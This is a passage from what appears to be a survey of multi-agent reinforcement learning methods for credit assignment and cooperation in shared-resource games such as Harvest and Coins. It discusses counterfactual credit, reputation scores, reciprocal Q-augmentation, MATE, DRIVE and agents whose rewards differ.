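A learned model can also miss joint effects because of its form. In a game from *COSAC* (2026), two agents each pick one of four actions and get +1 if both picks are odd or both are even, and −1 otherwise. If the picks are random, every action earns zero on average, so a model that adds up a separate value for each agent's action gives no credit to any action. *COSAC* adds terms for pairs of actions.

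### Damage that appears later

Suppose an agent in Harvest eats the last apple in a patch that would have produced 30 more. At that step, the group has one more apple than it would have had without the agent, so a one-step difference reward is +1. By the end of the episode, the group has 29 fewer apples than it would have had without the agent, so the one-step reward has the wrong sign even though it was calculated exactly.

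Adding up the agent's one-step rewards over the rest of the episode doesn't correct this, because at every later step the patch is dead with or without the agent.

Exact credit in FLARE has the same gap. A fireline, a strip of ground cleared of fuel, may stop the fire many steps after a crew digs it, but the crew gets credit only for burning prevented in the step when it digs. In an episode Moghaddasi chose in advance, ground crews trained on exact credit favoured spraying the flames directly. One episode is weak evidence, but a reward for immediate results would encourage this behaviour.

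Replaying to the end of the episode would count later effects, but it takes more computation and adds noise. Replaying each of 20 actions 16 times for each of eight agents requires 2,560 replays for a single moment. Even then, the random error was about as large as the credit. COMA's critic is also meant to predict effects to the end of the episode, without replays, but FLARE shows that such a critic can badly misjudge a single action.

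### Gifts that nobody sees

An agent may also be unable to observe a contribution that helped it. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) gives the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking space free while you are out. Sparing an apple in Harvest can also be a hidden gift.

The test has two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent gets another 1 if both doors are open. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it so the other can use it. Agents see only the nine squares around them, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has already used it. Dropping the key after using it doesn't reduce an agent's own reward, so the task poses a credit assignment problem without a social dilemma.

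Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning methods, including COMA. After training with any of them, agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. With COMA and several other team methods, agents almost stopped dropping the key and rarely opened even their own doors. Giving agents information about whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

Telling each agent its own last action did help. With this information, agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward, opened both doors much more often than random agents. They had a memory, so they could connect dropping the key with the reward that came later. COMA and two other methods still failed when given the same information.

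The successful agents' results varied a lot from run to run. Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation with a correction for how the shared reward changes as agents learn. The correction needs the reward split into individual and shared parts, but not access to the other agent's policy. The experiments had only two agents, and Malenfant and Richards don't know why the PPO-based methods kept failing. Still, the experiments show that an agent may learn to cooperate from a record of its own actions, without estimating those of other agents.

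### Separating an action from luck

Good results can also come from luck or from other agents' work. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes a girl who plays soccer badly in a new team but wins because a teammate is excellent. After the win, an ordinary learning rule makes all her mistakes more likely. The paper's method adjusts the result the agent should have expected, using what it finds out later, such as the teammate's skill, as long as the agent's own action didn't affect that information.

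Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train counterfactual world models for this purpose in *Look Back*. A counterfactual world model starts from what happened and predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and the random events had stayed the same. An ordinary world model instead simulates a new future with new random events.

One test is a game in which each agent sees a number and tries to choose that number. Every agent's reward is the negative of the sum of all the agents' squared errors. Suppose an agent is off by 2, which subtracts 4 from the reward, and the others' errors subtract 200, for a total reward of −204. An ordinary model might predict that the others' errors would subtract 150 instead of 200 if the agent chose the right number, so that choice would seem to improve the reward by 54. A counterfactual model keeps the 200 and gives the correct improvement,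 4.

Kim and colleagues found that, with many agents, counterfactual models were easier to learn than ordinary ones and led to better policies. With learned models, comparing four outcomes for each of 20 agents also takes only one play of the real game per update, instead of 61. The game suits the method particularly well, because the others' errors add to the agent's own and don't depend on what it does.

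Another test used the dinosaur game in Google's Chrome browser, in which a single player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. Kim and colleagues had no paired examples of different actions under the same random conditions. They trained an ordinary image-generating model of the game, inferred the random input that would have produced each observed image, and generated the image again from that input with a different action. The table gives averages over 15 training runs, with the standard deviation after ±.

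| Alternative outcomes | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Real game, new random events | 7.3 ± 14.2 | 103.6 |
| Real game, same random events | 3.3 ± 0.4 | 113.9 |
| Learned model, new random events | 7.9 ± 14.1 | 97.5 |
| Learned model, same random events | 3.8 ± 1.2 | 109.0 |

Keeping the random events the same roughly halved the collisions, and the learned model did almost as well as the real game. But the large standard deviations suggest that a few bad runs raised the other averages. One run in fifteen with about 60 collisions per 100 obstacles would be enough to do this. So the method may mainly prevent failed runs and have little effect on a typical one.

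In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) combine the same kind of comparison with Shapley values to divide a reward among one agent's successive actions. The method accounts for delayed rewards as well as luck. For example, if an early choice leads to a coin flip, a later action that can't affect the coin gets no credit. They tested the method on small single-agent games.

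Shared resources would be a harder test for these methods. Kim and colleagues prove that the size of the model's errors limits how far the learning signal can be off on average, and that holding random events fixed reduces noise when their effect is much larger than that of their interaction with the agent's action. In Harvest, that interaction could be strong. If an agent spares an apple, its neighbours may walk to a different tree, eat different apples and change where new ones grow. The model would have to predict all of this, even with the random events held fixed.

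## Selfish, unequal and partly informed agents

Even a perfect estimate of an agent's impact has no effect if the agent's owner refuses to use it. A fishing company, for example, has no obvious reason to install software that subtracts its neighbours' losses from its own profit. Methods for shared-resource games usually assume that every agent learns from the estimate. They also tend to assume that agents are alike, that the rewards never change, and that each agent can see what the others do and earn.

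### Who would accept a rewritten reward?

Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski raised this objection in a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They considered changing the agents' rewards but rejected the idea as unrealistic, because they doubted that persuading people to harvest more sustainably would solve most real shared-resource problems. Willis and colleagues found that agents can keep more than an equal share of their own reward, so the owners would have to give up less, but they would still have to agree to the change.

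The objection is weaker when one party owns all the agents. A company with a fleet of warehouse robots can train them on any reward it likes, including the group's total or the taxes set by LOPT's central planner. It still has a credit assignment problem because, as Guo and colleagues point out, an agent that receives a common reward can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing.

Dougherty and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and instead gave each of ten agents in a copy of Harvest a public reputation score based on its impact. An agent's score fell when it ate an apple and rose when it passed near one without eating it. Both changes were larger for isolated apples, which matter most for regrowth. Unlike EMuReL's impact score, this one distinguishes help from harm. Agents could see the scores of others in view and had the time-out beam, so in principle they could learn to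 target those with the lowest scores.

With the scores, the agents used the beam slightly less than without them, and rewards, sustainability and equality hardly changed. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that the agents' policies may have been too similar for the scores to be useful. An agent that stops to punish an offender also loses harvesting time, while everyone shares the benefit, so the scores may have created a second public-good problem. The experiment was small, but the result fits the earlier distinction between information and reward.

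### Reciprocal Q-augmentation

An agent can also make it in a selfish partner's interest to cooperate without changing the partner's reward. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for two-player games in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*.

Each agent learns Q(own action, other's action), the return it expects from a pair of actions. It also learns to predict how the other agent will respond to each action it might take. It then chooses actions using

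Q(own, other) + α Q(predicted response, own)

The second term is the return the agent would expect if it swapped places with the other agent. As with self-referenced preferences, the agent judges the other's outcome by its own experience, so it never needs to see the other's rewards. The agent learns one policy with this term added and a hostile one with it subtracted.

The table shows this calculation for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and α set to 1.

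| Value used | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped payoff added | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Swapped payoff subtracted | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

With the term added, the agent cooperates whatever the other agent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a third small game, two such agents reached the best possible total payoff and stayed there. They also did so when the two players' payoffs differed, as long as both ranked the outcomes in the same order.

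The same agent does badly against a selfish partner. When Morri and colleagues paired it with a PPO learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earned 0.7 per round and the PPO learner earned 3.7. The method leaves the reward unchanged, but the added term changes what the agent maximizes, much as an altruistic reward would, so an owner who won't accept an altruistic reward has little reason to accept this method.

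Morri and colleagues therefore let the agent switch between its two policies. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse off the other player's actions leave it than a cooperator's would. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses its hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then goes back to cooperating. The table shows the two players' combined reward per round when the other player is an ordinary PPO learner. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less.

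| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | Switching agent trained beforehand | Switching agent learning at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

Two players can reach a total of 5.99 in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if both almost always cooperate, so the switching agent got about 3 per round instead of the 1 that each of two defectors gets. This answers the objection well, because even a selfish owner would want to use this agent. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) reports a similar effect, in which agents that got an extra reward for returning good or bad treatment steered purely selfish learners towards cooperation.

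The evidence is weaker in games more like Cleanup. In CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version on a 4-by-5 grid, the combined reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the agent that always cooperates. With five runs each and typical variations of 2 to 5 points, these differences could be due to chance. The switching agent had learned to punish by zapping, which stops the other player from moving or cleaning for five rounds.

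The method also requires both players to see the whole state of the game, and Morri and colleagues chose two-player games because a player then knows who is responsible for any defection. In Harvest with twelve agents, an agent that retaliates by stripping a patch would hurt all eleven others, not only the defector.

Similar differences appear in larger groups where only some agents have a social term. Guilt works only if most of the group has it, whereas one envious agent was enough in Harvest. EMuReL got its best results with guilt alone, in groups where every agent had it, so selfish newcomers could probably exploit those groups too.

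### Broken protocols and lost messages

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested what happens when one agent stops taking part. In their method, MATE, agents reward and penalize each other with tokens. At each step:

1. An agent checks whether its reward and prospects are at least as good as it expected. If so, it sends a token worth 1 to each neighbour.
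2. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. It replies with +1 if the result is at least as good as expected and −1 if it is not.
3. Each agent adds the highest token and the lowest reply it received to its reward.

In Coins, an agent that takes another's coin gains 1, and the coin's owner loses 2. If the thief did at least as well as it expected, it sends the owner a token, which raises the owner's reward to −1. That is still worse than the owner expected, so the owner replies with −1, which cancels the thief's gain. No agent has to estimate the thief's impact, because the harmed agent's reply signals it.

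Phan and colleagues tested three ways one agent could break the protocol: ignoring it completely, sending no tokens (and so getting no replies), or sending tokens but ignoring the replies. In Coins with four agents, the group's total reward fell in all three cases but stayed above that of independent learners. It fell furthest when the agent ignored the protocol completely. In Harvest with twelve agents, the total reward didn't change in any of the three cases.

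Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to communication range, since agents in Harvest exchange tokens only with nearby agents. Group size may also contribute, because one agent is a much smaller share of a group of twelve than of a group of four. The experiments measured the group's performance but not whether the agent that broke the protocol gained, which its owner would want to know.

They also made messages fail at random. In Coins, cooperation fell when just 10% of the steps in an exchange failed, whereas in Harvest it held up fairly well until the failure rate reached 80%. Even at 80%, MATE did better than independent learners in both games by most measures. This is surprising, because a reply arrives only if four steps succeed (sending and receiving the token, then sending and receiving the reply). At that rate, a reply arrives once in 625 exchanges and a token once in 25. The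 penalties had almost disappeared, so the tokens themselves probably explain part of MATE's advantage.

MATE's tokens add new reward rather than transferring it from the sender, so real businesses using MATE would need outside money. The size of the tokens also matters. In Coins, when tokens were worth more than 1, a single agent often managed to bribe the others to stay away while it collected the coins. In Harvest, when tokens were worth 4, most agents gained more from rewarding each other for doing nothing than from picking apples.

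### Agents that are not alike

If one agent earns more per apple than another, a gap in their rewards no longer shows that either has behaved badly. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one with a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a loyal partner, the betrayer gets five years and the partner three, so a method that compares their sentences would treat the betrayer as the victim.

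To see how learning agents handle this, they made four unequal versions of Coins, with two agents, and Harvest, with ten:

| Game | What differs |
|---|---|
| Coins, rewards | One agent gets 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. Losing a coin to the other costs them 3 and 1 respectively |
| Coins, actions | When one of the agents takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps |
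| Harvest, rewards | Five agents get 1.5 per apple and five get 0.5 |
| Harvest, actions | Five agents have a wider beam for removing others from play |

In Harvest with unequal rewards, inequity aversion penalized the low-reward agents so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving and left the apples to the high-reward agents. A similar method, which penalizes an agent when its own and others' rewards are out of balance, led the low-reward agents to target the high-reward ones with their beams, since removing them from play was a way to close the gap.

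Demir and colleagues changed both methods in three ways. The most important is probably that agents no longer compare their running totals of recent reward directly. Each total is first rescaled to the range that the agent has experienced so far:

ê = (e − lowest e) / (highest e − lowest e)

A high-reward agent with a total of 15 in a range from 0 to 30 and a low-reward agent with 5 in a range from 0 to 10 both score 0.5, so neither incurs a penalty for envy or guilt. The second change is the agent-specific penalty multiplier mentioned earlier. The third change limits what agents know about each other.

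With all three changes, both agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to take only their own coins, while independent learners took every coin and ended with an average return of about zero. In Harvest with unequal rewards, both types harvested and the low-reward agents no longer singled out the high-reward ones. The modified methods also led to more cooperation in the two games with unequal actions. Demir and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs and report them as learning curves, without giving final numbers. They tested the changes only together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

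The rescaling uses the range of totals an agent has experienced, not the range it could have achieved, which is a weakness that these games don't test. An agent that others have exploited from the beginning may have a range from 0 to 2, so it gets a perfect score of 1 when its total is 2. For a full-time cleaner that has never earned anything, the formula divides zero by zero.

### Does equal impact mean equal responsibility?

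Demir and colleagues justify larger multipliers for more influential agents by comparing them to progressive taxes. In Harvest, they multiplied the penalties of high-reward and wide-beam agents by 6 and those of the others by 4. In Coins with unequal rewards, the multipliers were 12 for the high-reward agent and 4 for the low-reward one.

The Coins game shows how much this differs from penalizing agents for the harm they do. The table gives the results when one agent takes the other's coin. The last column compares the group's total with what it would have been if the owner had collected it.

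| Who takes whose coin | Taker gains | Owner loses | Change in total | Compared with leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Low-reward takes high-reward's | 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 | −4 |
| High-reward takes low-reward's | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |

When the high-reward agent takes the other's coin, the group loses nothing, because the low-reward agent would have earned only 0.5 from it. A difference reward based on the group's total would therefore give the high-reward agent no reason to stop, but strongly discourage the low-reward agent from doing the same. The multipliers instead discourage mainly the high-reward agent. EMuReL would probably give the two thefts similar impact scores, since each removes one coin from view.

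Equal impact on the environment shouldn't automatically mean equal responsibility, because the same physical change can reduce the group's total by 4 points or not at all, depending on which agent makes it. If the aim is for both agents to do reasonably well, the group's total is the wrong measure of harm, since it stays the same when the richer agent takes points from the poorer one.

An agent's influence over the environment isn't a reliable guide to the size of its multiplier either. In Coins with unequal actions, one agent could change which coins appeared, yet Demir and colleagues gave it a multiplier of 8 and the ordinary agent 13.5. When both agents were selfish, this power hurt the agent that had it, because after it stole a coin, only its own coins appeared, and the ordinary agent took most of them. The larger multiplier seems to have gone to the agent that had the advantage in practice.

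### When the rewards change

A signal that works at one scale of reward may fail at another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for MATE's fixed tokens. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from exploiting a cooperator and S from being exploited. MATE makes cooperation the better choice only if a token is worth at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. In the paper's example, R is −1, P is −2, T is 0 and S is −3, so a token worth 1 is just enough. If every payoff becomes four times as large, the token has to be worth at least 4.

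Their method, DRIVE, replaces the fixed token with a difference between rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts it from its own recent average reward and replies with the result, and both agents adjust their rewards by that amount. Suppose a defector gets 0 while the cooperator it exploits averages −3. The reply is −3. The defector adds it to its reward and ends up with −3, while the cooperator subtracts it and ends up with 0. This swaps their payoffs, and cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Multiplying all the rewards by four also multiplies the reply by four, so the incentive to cooperate remains.

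Altmann and colleagues trained agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and Harvest while changing the rewards in four ways. The rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to under 2% of it, started at ten times the original size and rose in steps, or swung repeatedly down to zero. The first three changes barely affected DRIVE, and under the fourth it recovered after brief dips. MATE had matched DRIVE when rewards were constant, but when they changed, it cooperated well only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards. In some of the other cases, it did worse than independent learners.

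Inequity aversion also did badly in Coins, perhaps because its envy and guilt weights did not suit the game. Altmann and colleagues used the weights that Hughes and colleagues had found best in Cleanup and Harvest. Changing rewards are probably not the reason, because the penalties in inequity aversion are proportional to the rewards, which should make it as immune to changes in them as DRIVE.

The test covers only changes that affect all agents equally and leave the dilemma intact. If one agent's apples became three times as valuable as its neighbour's, the neighbour would reply with a negative number even when both were harvesting responsibly. DRIVE would then penalize the first agent for having more valuable apples, the mistake that rescaling is meant to prevent.

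DRIVE also depends on honest reports, and a defector can avoid the penalty by never sending its reward. By Altmann and colleagues' analysis, a silent defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps T, which is more than the R it would get by cooperating. They argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange, but exchanges between two cooperators change nothing in this game, so it gives up little. They acknowledge that no method based on agents' own reports can punish an agent that always defects and never reports.

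### Seeing only part of the group

In Demir and colleagues' third change, an agent no longer has access to every agent's running total. It directly receives the rescaled totals of only the agents it can see, within an 11 by 11 square. For each of the others, it uses the most recent figure held by any agent in view.

The modified methods outperformed the originals despite having less information, but only Harvest really tested this, because in Coins each agent could see the whole map. Demir and colleagues also did not run the modified methods with full information, so restricting information may still have reduced cooperation. The result shows that agents can manage without a central record of everyone's rewards, provided that they answer each other honestly.

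The information also has to be recent, because with the settings in these experiments a running total loses half its value in about six steps if the agent earns nothing more. Demir and colleagues found that the average age of the figures quickly became low during training, presumably because the agents met often enough. Relaying information this way would help less with EMuReL, which also needs everyone's actions. Each impact score describes only the last action, so a relayed score would be out of date when it arrived.
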